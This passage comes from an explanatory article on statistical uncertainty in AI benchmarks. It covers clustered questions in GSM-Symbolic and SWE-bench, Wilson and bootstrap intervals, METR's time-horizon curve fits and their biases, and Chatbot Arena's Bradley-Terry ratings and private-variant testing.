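Qiu measured the effect on real model answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model from Alibaba answered 20 variants of each of 250 GSM-Symbolic templates, with 64 attempts at each problem. Qiu treated this pool of answers as the population and drew 1,000 small benchmarks from it for each of four designs. Each benchmark had 100 problems, 16 attempts at each, and the same mix of difficulty levels, so the designs differed only in the number of templates. Each 95% interval was meant to contain the score on the whole pool.

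| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, assuming independence | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The interval that assumes independence stayed between 13.4 and 13.8 points wide in every row, while the true spread more than tripled. In a separate run, on templates that Qiu had not used to estimate ρ, the interval's coverage fell from 0.99 with 100 templates to 0.54. The 0.99 is too high because the benchmarks drew a large share of a limited pool without replacement, so their scores varied less than they would have with independent draws.

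The SWE-bench experiment used the public results of 129 coding systems and benchmarks of 40 tasks. Repositories differ much less than maths templates do, with a median ρ of 0.034. The interval that assumes independence therefore did fairly well, with coverage of 0.95 for randomly chosen tasks and 0.83 when all 40 came from one repository. Resampling repositories did worse, with coverage of 0.91 for eight repositories, 0.82 for four, 0.53 for two and 0.00 for one. Part of the shortfall comes from a bias of 3 to 4 points, which arose because Qiu drew small and large repositories equally often while the target score counted all 500 tasks equally.

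### Why a few groups are not enough

With a single repository, every bootstrap sample is the same 40 tasks. All the refits are identical, and the interval has no width.

With two equal-sized repositories, the refits can take only three values, because each sample contains the first repository twice, the second twice, or one of each. The standard error depends on the difference between two numbers, which may be close to zero by chance. It is also too small on average by a factor of √(1/2), just as the bootstrap standard error of a mean is too small when there are few points, except that here the number of groups determines the factor.

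By that estimate, ten templates should give coverage of about 0.90. Qiu got 0.85, probably because the ten templates were split across three difficulty levels, which left only three or four to resample per level.

In simulations from *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (2026), the coverage of a bootstrap standard-error interval improved slowly as groups were added, from 87% with 10 groups to 93% with 30 and 93.6% with 50, even though ρ was at most 0.05. The coverage of a jackknife interval stayed between 94.8% and 95.6% throughout.

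No method can estimate the variation between repositories from a sample that contains only one. Qiu therefore estimated ρ from other data and widened the interval that assumes independence by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, ρ came from a pilot run on 15 other source questions, and coverage on the concentrated benchmarks rose to between 0.93 and 0.98. On SWE-bench, ρ came from the published results of ten other systems, and coverage was 0.94 to 0.95 even with one repository.

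The pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, against 1,600 for one evaluation, so it is worthwhile only if the analyst reuses ρ many times. On SWE-bench, the earlier results required no new model calls, and estimating ρ from three systems worked nearly as well as using ten. But ρ varies between systems, from 0.007 to 0.073 for the middle 90% of submissions, so a borrowed value suits a typical system better than an unusual one. The correction also failed for a different score, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was 0.85 with 20 templates and 0.76 with ten.

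### Deciding what counts as a group

Saravanan and colleagues recommend resampling in whatever way comes closest to physically repeating the experiment. Following this principle, D'Oro and colleagues kept their 15 apps fixed when resampling, because they had chosen the apps by hand and would use the same ones if they repeated the experiment. Their interval therefore describes performance only on those 15 apps.

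The same principle applies when choosing whether to treat subject or difficulty as a group. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each small benchmark took all its problems from 12 of the combinations, ρ was 0.40 and the interval that assumes independence covered the truth 58% of the time. When every benchmark had the same mix of combinations, coverage was 99%. A large ρ therefore makes this interval too narrow only if a repetition of the benchmark would contain different groups.

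Groups can also overlap even when their labels differ. The 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic derive from only 100 original questions, because most questions have versions at two or three difficulty levels. Qiu first divided the templates into pilot and test sets separately within each level, and found that 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 questions in the pilot also appeared in the test set. Splitting by original question didn't change the results for ordinary accuracy but made the correction for 16 attempts look worse.

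On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that the number of neighboring pairs of models too close to separate depended on how the questions were grouped. Of nine pairs, six were too close when questions were grouped by subject, five when each subject was split in half, and all nine when questions were grouped into four bands of difficulty. Random groups gave four, the same as assuming the questions were independent.

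### Wilson intervals for small sets of independent questions

Bootstrap intervals for accuracy can also fail when questions are independent. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every bootstrap sample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. With a true accuracy of 95%, this happens 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, and the interval misses the true value each time, so coverage can't be much above 64%. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) measured 66% coverage in simulations for both the percentile and Wald intervals.

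The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by computing the standard error at the candidate value instead of the measured one. It contains every p for which the measured accuracy lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for the two endpoints gives

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

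The center of this interval is the accuracy the model would have if it had answered about four more questions and got half of them right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared the methods on small sets of pass-or-fail results. The simulations used independent questions and twelve true pass rates between 0.02 and 0.98, with 2,000 datasets per setting. Arawjo also drew random subsets of real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the score on the full benchmark as the truth.

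| Items | Percentile bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Percentile bootstrap, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.694 | 0.956 | 0.855 | 0.961 |
| 30 | 0.797 | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.956 |
| 50 | 0.878 | 0.952 | 0.936 | 0.958 |
| 100 | 0.914 | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.962 |

The bootstrap probably did better on real results because seven of the twelve simulated pass rates were at most 0.10 or at least 0.90, where perfect or zero scores are common. Even on real results, it needed between 50 and 100 items to reach 95% coverage. The bootstrap t interval, which works well for skewed measurements, did worst on the simulated pass-or-fail data, with a coverage of 0.598 at 15 items. Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

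Repeated attempts at one task often produce very small samples. D'Oro and colleagues ran simulations based on their phone-app results. With three attempts at each configuration, the Wald interval contained the true success rate 25% of the time and the Wilson interval about 95% of the time.

### Small samples with groups

The Wilson formula still assumes independence, so it needs the design effect too. Anglin tested several ways to combine the two corrections on a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The probability that a text classifier was correct varied by person, following a beta distribution, which is confined between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Given a person's probability, the classifier's results on that person's texts were independent, and ρ was about 0.11. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of people from 5 to 50, with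 an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person.

The adjusted Wilson interval replaces n with a smaller number:

$$n^*=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}\left(\frac{1.96}{t}\right)^2$$

The first factor is the effective sample size. The second corrects for the small number of people, with t taken from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of people minus one. With 20 people and 30 texts each, n is 600, the design effect is 4.2 and t is 2.09, so n* is about 126. For a measured accuracy of 90%, using n* instead of n widens the Wilson interval from 87.3%–92.2% to 83.5%–94.1%.

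With about 30 texts per person, intervals from a formula that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed close to 95% for the adjusted Wilson interval and for an adjusted version of the Agresti–Coull interval, which simplifies the Wilson interval by adding two successes and two failures to the data. The cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95%, and it was below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

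Anglin improved both grouped bootstraps by adding an imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling. With 20 people, coverage was then 0.917 for the cluster bootstrap and 0.947 for the hierarchical bootstrap. The hierarchical bootstrap did better partly by coincidence, because two errors nearly cancel. With 20 groups, a bootstrap interval is about 9% too narrow, and with 30 texts per group, the second draw makes it about 10% too wide.

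With only three texts per person, grouping mattered less. Coverage was about 92% for the plain bootstrap even with the extra observations, close to 95% for the adjusted cluster bootstrap, and consistently above 95% for the hierarchical bootstrap. Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap for groups this small and the adjusted formulas for larger groups. The main nested simulations all used the same average accuracy and ρ, so the ranking of the methods could change for a weaker classifier or more similar texts.

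The formulas apply only to simple proportions. Anglin still uses the bootstrap for F1, a score that combines the share of relevant texts a classifier finds with the share of its selections that are relevant. In a separate simulation with 30 to 100 independent texts, one in ten of them relevant, the plain percentile interval rarely reached 90% coverage. Adding one imaginary text for each of the four possible outcomes (a correct or incorrect yes, a correct or incorrect no) raised coverage to about 95% in almost every setting.

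## METR's time horizons: a two-parameter curve fitted to few tasks

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for a chart that gives each AI system a 50% time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The 12 hours refers to human working time, and AIs usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

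A time horizon, unlike a benchmark accuracy, comes from a curve with two fitted parameters, so its error bar depends on the curve's shape as well as the choice of tasks.

### How METR computes a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, with one to 20 tasks per family. METR times several engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks where this gave no usable time, METR uses an expert's estimate. Each AI attempts each task several times, usually eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

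For each AI separately, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is ordinary logistic regression on the logarithm of t, rearranged. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. A success rate of 0.8 requires (t/h)^β = 1/4, so

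$$H_{50}=h,\qquad H_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, which roughly reproduce METR's figures for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Because both horizons are calculated from the same two parameters, better results on long tasks can lower an AI's 80% horizon.

The fit chooses the h and β that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i\bigl[s_i\ln p(t_i)+(1-s_i)\ln(1-p(t_i))\bigr],$$

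where s_i is the share of attempts at task i that succeeded. The weight w_i is one divided by the square root of the size of the task's family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### What the bootstrap redraws

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recomputes the weights for each refit. It resamples families and tasks because a second suite built on the same principles would contain other families, and different tasks within a family. Resampling attempts accounts for randomness in the AI's performance on a given task.

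The third level, redrawing attempts, adds little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the 50% describes the mix of tasks more than the odds on any one of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 AIs, all attempts at a task agreed in 83% of cases. The fitted curves would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. When all eight attempts at a task agree, redrawing them changes nothing, so the width of the interval depends almost entirely on the tasks and families.

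In March 2026 METR published an analysis of how much its time horizons depend on its own choices. It judged the choice of tasks to be the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and the interval is designed to measure this uncertainty.

### Changing the tasks

METR had partly tested those intervals two months earlier, when it revised the suite. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks, altered 53 of the remaining 155, and added 73. Here are some of the horizons before and after the revision, in minutes, with 95% intervals.

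| AI | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

METR lists old and new estimates for seven AIs, and six of the new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell by 57%. One miss in seven is worse than it sounds, because the old intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and about two thirds of the new suite came from the old one. Some of the fall may be due to new testing software, under which GPT-4o's horizon dropped from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the same tasks.

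METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, resampling the old suite could not have accounted for the shift. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

A few tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon of one AI. The statements and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, and METR refitted the curves without them in case AIs had seen the answers in training. Most 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong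 at this kind of optimization work. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how sensitive the estimate is to a few tasks. The lower figure is well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

### How five-minute tasks move a 12-hour horizon

No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. For Opus 4.6, the curve with h = 12 and β = 0.6 still predicts 37% success at 30 hours, so the suite has no tasks on the part of the curve below 37%. The few long tasks give weak direct evidence of where success crosses 50%. The estimate therefore also relies on the assumption that success follows a logistic curve, whose slope comes largely from shorter tasks.

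METR showed how strong this effect is by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this strictly improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Failures on very easy tasks can lengthen an AI's estimated 50% time horizon because the fitting formula uses a logarithmic penalty. AIs occasionally fail such tasks, but a steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on them. Suppose an AI succeeds on 90% of a group of easy tasks. A curve that predicts 99.9% for that group has an average penalty of 0.69 per attempt, against 0.33 for a curve that predicts 90%. Fitting reduces the penalty by flattening the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

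Because of the same mechanism, a coding mistake had a large effect. Until March 3, 2026, METR's software maximized ten times the sum in the formula above, minus β². Subtracting β² is a standard device called regularization, which pulls β towards zero and so flattens the curve. A flatter curve crosses 50% at longer task lengths for strong AIs, which pass most of the suite, and at shorter ones for weak AIs. Removing the term cut the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. Every refit had included the same penalty, so the interval could not have revealed the mistake, just as the Chinchilla refits could not reveal that their optimizer had stopped early.

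### Other curves

No known theory implies that success should follow a logistic curve, so METR tried about ten alternatives. One gave all AIs the same slope, and another capped success at 99.5% to allow for slips on trivial tasks. Others used curves with thicker tails, minimized squared error instead of the logarithmic penalty, or replaced the formula with smoothed observed success rates. Most alternatives lowered recent AIs' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raised their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Opus 4.6's horizons changed the most because they were closest to the upper limit of the task suite.

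METR then checked which curve best predicted an AI's results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. The common slope did best. Several others, including the logistic curve METR uses, were about equally good, so we can't tell from the data which of them to trust at 12 hours. Almost all the alternatives stayed inside the published intervals, but only because those intervals are so wide.

For some older AIs, the choice of curve shape affects the estimated time horizon more than the interval allows for. Nguyen and Fithian kept the common slope but let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, a spline, fitted to all 26 AIs together. Both versions of their model predicted results on held-out task families better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. METR had tried splines unsuccessfully, probably because it fitted a separate one for each AI and had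 too little data for that.

The shared spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. A logistic curve on log time can't fit the flat stretch. For the six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the spline's estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. As with the straight line through curved data, the bootstrap refits did not reveal that the curve had the wrong shape.

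It also changes what a step on the chart means. Going from three minutes to 30 takes a much smaller improvement in the AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are factors of ten. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's fitted ability without converting it into minutes, the points fell almost exactly on METR's original horizons after rescaling. The chart may be a good record of ability even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

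METR agrees that a spline would be better in principle. It has kept two parameters because the method is easy to understand, there are too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and reproducing the analysis already takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require more tasks, about 300 highly varied ones in each range of lengths, since an AI that reliable would fail only about three of them.

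### Errors in the human times

The task lengths on the horizontal axis of every fit are uncertain too. METR estimated from tasks that several people had finished that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor to about 1.6. For expert estimates with no timed attempt, the factor is four.

METR's bootstrap does not resample the human times, so each task keeps its one recorded time. An analyst could also resample the human attempts, but many tasks have only a few, and 29% have no usable times to resample. Omitting this step affects the width of the interval less than one might expect. The recorded times already contain errors, so bootstrap samples with different tasks also have different errors, and the refits vary accordingly. But the refits cannot be used to detect bias, because each has as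 much noise in its human times as the original data, so they are all biased in the same direction.

Errors in recorded task times bias the 50% horizons of the strongest AIs upwards. Overestimating a task's length moves it up the list, so the longest recorded times include more than their share of overestimates. An AI that solves a "20-hour" task that really takes eight hours gets credit for 20. The 80% horizons are biased downwards because some difficult tasks have recorded times that are too short. An AI's failures on these tasks look like failures on easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve.

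The simpler of the two corrections METR tried was to cap every recorded time at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, and METR took this as a sign that the long horizons did not come from gross overestimates of how long the long tasks take. This is weak evidence, because those horizons are longer than any task in the capped data.

The other correction, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds noise to the data to estimate what the result would be with no noise. METR generated 200 datasets for each of several amounts of added noise by multiplying the human times by random factors, with a typical size matched to the errors it believed were already there, and refitted the curve to each dataset. If the data start with one unit of noise variance, adding λ units gives 1 + λ. METR fitted the ratio of the new horizon to the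 observed one with the curve e^(bλ) and took its value at λ = −1, where the noise would be zero.

For Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon increased as noise increased, and extrapolating back to zero noise reduced it by 36%. The table gives the model's 50% horizon in hours for four of the curves. The uncorrected values for all but the first curve are back-calculated from METR's percentages.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, SIMEX | Private tasks | Private tasks, SIMEX |
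|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The correction brings the four curves close together, which suggests that much of their disagreement came from how noise affects each one. Each of METR's changes alone leaves the horizon well inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but together they move it to the very bottom of that interval.

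SIMEX doesn't establish how large the bias is. It extrapolates beyond the data by assuming that the exponential curve continues backwards. The simulations were also erratic. Adding one unit of noise to the data for Opus 4.6 left the horizon unchanged in some datasets and raised it by 150% in others. The method failed for one of the smoothed curves because some noisy refits never crossed 50%. SIMEX also assumes that the errors are independent and of known size. METR measured the errors of its estimates on tasks that people had also completed, but only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have human timings. If the estimators tended to overestimate how long the longest tasks take, SIMEX would not detect it. METR estimates that correcting for the bias would lower the leading AIs' 50% horizons by about 30%, with anything from 0 to 60% possible, and raise 80% horizons by about 20%.

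### Too wide and too narrow

The intervals have drawn complaints from both directions. Cotra, who works at METR, finds it very hard to tell capability levels apart at the level of today's leading AIs. METR said much the same about Opus 4.5, when its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, too wide to tell whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With the revised suite and the corrected fit, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4. This interval is narrower but still extends roughly a factor of two each way, and a factor of two is four to seven months of progress at the rates METR has measured.

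METR replies that the chart was made to estimate a trend, and that a factor of two is small compared with horizons that range from seconds to hours. It adds that comparisons between AIs are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because all the AIs attempt the same tasks and a lucky choice of tasks tends to help them all. The published intervals don't reflect this, since METR bootstraps each AI separately. Refitting two AIs to the same bootstrap samples and recording the ratio of their horizons each time would account for this. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new AI is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

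The opposite complaint is that METR treats the human times as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%. This modest change is expected if resampling the tasks already covers much of the independent error. Errors that all the tasks share are far more serious. If the people METR timed were consistently slower or faster than the typical professional, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

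METR had defended both choices before this post. It ignored failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to task length, though it accepts that counting them would lengthen the human times. Its original study also found that adding independent noise to the times had little effect. The March 2026 analysis supports that finding for 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. Problems began when the horizons approached the length of the longest tasks.

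Both sides agree that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for instance if METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

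### Horizons past 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on that suite, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

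Longer tasks extend the suite's range, but they again raise the problem of measuring human times, because timing several engineers on a week-long task is expensive. In the January suite, 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more already relied on estimates. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of such tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty need not keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If difficulty flattened again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon would jump with little change in the AI, and a logistic fit would not show the flat stretch.

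## Chatbot leaderboards: ratings fitted to votes

METR's horizons depend on tasks that a program can mark. Many requests to chatbots have no correct answer to check, so the best-known chatbot leaderboard ranks models by votes. Anyone can type a prompt on its website, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Researchers at Berkeley launched the site, now called Arena, as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. By January 2024, 90,051 users had cast 243,329 votes on about 50 models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

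The share of votes that a model wins is a poor score, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives each competitor one rating, θ. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

This is the same logistic curve that METR uses, with the difference in ratings in place of the logarithm of task length. Arena displays the ratings on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning and a 17-point lead means winning 52.4% of the time.

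### Fitting three ratings

Suppose people compare three models, A, B and C, with 100 votes on each pair.

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Win rate from the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 62.5% |
| B against C | 60 | 62.5% |
| A against C | 76 | 73.5% |

The fitted ratings are the ones that make these votes most probable. For this model, they make each competitor's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 136 for A, 100 for B and 64 for C. Ratings of 1,089, 1,000 and 911 meet this condition. For example, A's lead of 89 points over B implies 62.5 wins, and its lead of 178 over C implies 73.5, for a total of 136. The fitted win rates differ slightly from the observed ones because two rating differences must describe three pairs. The win rates depend only on differences between ratings, so the analyst must fix the overall level, here by making the ratings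 average 1,000.

A pairs bootstrap resamples the 300 votes, keeping each vote's matchup and winner together. The 95% intervals are 1,054 to 1,123 for A, 966 to 1,034 for B and 877 to 946 for C, or about 34 points on either side of each rating.

Arena ranks a model at one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. In the example, A, B and C rank 1, 2 and 3. With a quarter of the votes in the same proportions, the intervals would be twice as wide. The intervals of A and B would then overlap, so both would rank first. C would rank second, since only A's interval would lie entirely above C's.

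With 50 models, a few ordinary 95% intervals will probably miss the true ratings. Chiang and colleagues therefore based their ranks on wider intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing all the true ratings at once. This leaves at most a 5% chance that any model is ranked worse than its true rank.

### The Arena team's check

Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the sandwich estimator, a formula that needs no refits. It combines the size of each vote's gradient with the curvature of the fitting loss. In large samples it gives correct standard errors for the best-fitting ratings even if real win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve.

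The team first replayed 213,576 real votes. The sandwich intervals were wider than the bootstrap's in small samples, narrower in large ones, and steadier at all sample sizes. Both kinds always contained their target, but this is weak evidence because the team used the wider intervals meant for ranks, and the target was only the fit to the full set of votes.

For a better test, the team simulated votes from invented ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula, then measured the coverage of ordinary intervals on those votes. Coverage was close to the nominal level, and the two methods gave almost identical widths. The main version had only 20 trials per setting, too few to detect a small shortfall in coverage. The team adopted the sandwich intervals because they were narrower in large samples.

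The simulated votes were independent and followed the model exactly, and the test shows that both kinds of interval work under those conditions. Real votes violate these conditions in several ways.

### Repeat voters and unequal matchups

One person's votes are not independent, since someone who likes long answers will keep favoring the same models. The average user cast only 2.7 votes, but a few heavy voters can matter a lot. Suppose 90% of votes came from people who voted once and 10% from people who voted 100 times. The average vote would come from someone who cast 10.9 votes. With a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same person, the design effect would be about 1.5, and the correct standard errors would be about 22% larger than those that treat votes as independent. Resampling voters instead of votes would account for this, just as resampling sources does for questions that share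 a source.

Chiang and colleagues tested a way to detect abnormal voters by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. They tried it on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent 100 times. At the stricter setting it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, and missed the other 12 abnormal users. Such a filter removes some bad votes but leaves the dependence among ordinary people's votes.

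Arena also shows some models far more often than others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that in early 2025 individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the startup Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. If the Bradley-Terry formula were exactly right, this imbalance would affect only the widths of the intervals, but otherwise it also moves the ratings. In the example above, if the site had collected 1,000 votes on A against C instead of 100, with A still winning 76%, A's lead over B would grow from 89 points to 98 with no new votes between A and B.

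The operators correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair, which brings the lead back to 89. According to the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), this keeps scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. That is reasonable for pairs the site does show, but weighting can't make up for the missing votes on pairs it never shows.

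### Changing prompts and retired models

Many pairs of models are never compared directly because Arena retires old models. Singh and colleagues found that the site had practically stopped showing 205 of 243 public models. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, but a retired model keeps a rating based on the old prompts. The researchers simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks shifting halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final order. For a retired model, bootstrap samples contain only votes cast before its retirement, so its interval doesn't account for the shift.

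New ways of collecting votes can change the prompts too. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats it had converted into comparisons. The extra votes narrowed the intervals but also shifted the prompts towards coding and longer, harder requests. The new votes favored the model on the left of the screen, and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. Without those terms, every refit would have had the same biases, and the narrower intervals would have looked like an improvement.

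Too few comparisons can make the ratings infinite. The Bradley-Terry model gives finite ratings only if, however one divides the models into two groups, each group has won at least once against the other. In *SWE-Duel*, Minn, Sun and colleagues (2026) rated 11 coding agents from 50 matches in which the agents hid bugs for each other to find, and computed intervals from 1,000 resamples of the matches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had four losses and a draw. About 36% of bootstrap samples leave out the draw, and Gemini's best-fitting rating is then minus infinity unless the software limits it. In a smaller tournament between three versions of the software that runs the agents, the leader's rating was 0.73, with an interval from −0.25 to 5.56. The upper end implies odds of about 260 to 1 of beating an average competitor. Minn and colleagues sensibly describe the top six agents in the main tournament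 as one broad leading group. Even these wide intervals don't show how the results would change with new tasks, because every opponent faced the same tasks from a given agent and the bootstrap resampled only the matches.

### Private variants

The main dispute about Arena concerns unreleased models. Companies can enter several under anonymous labels, see their scores, and publish only the highest. Singh and colleagues found 27 such entries from Meta shortly before its Llama 4 release in April 2025, and 10 from Google. The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, a bias the next section explains. Resampling the published model's votes cannot detect this bias, because those votes contain no information about the other entries.

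In the researchers' simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single entry. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) that the size of this gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Part of the simulated gain came from real differences in quality between the variants rather than statistical error, so new votes would not remove it.

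Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, also entered one model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the intervals, roughly 20 points on either side, overlapped. The intervals were about the right width for a 17-point difference between identical models, but a reader who ranks models by score alone would put the copies several places apart.

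The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated privilege of a few companies, while LMArena says that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any company may submit as many variants as capacity allows. LMArena promised that if a company tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. The 2026 policy drops the 10-variant threshold and marks any score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes reduce the bias less if Arena keeps the old ones. For example, if it pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the bias due to chance remains.

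The stopping rule causes a smaller problem, because the usual interval assumes that the number of votes does not depend on the results. Under its 2025 policy, LMArena tested a public model for 3,000 votes, or fewer if the interval already separated the model from its neighbors. Testing was therefore more likely to stop early when chance had pushed a model's score away from its neighbors' scores.

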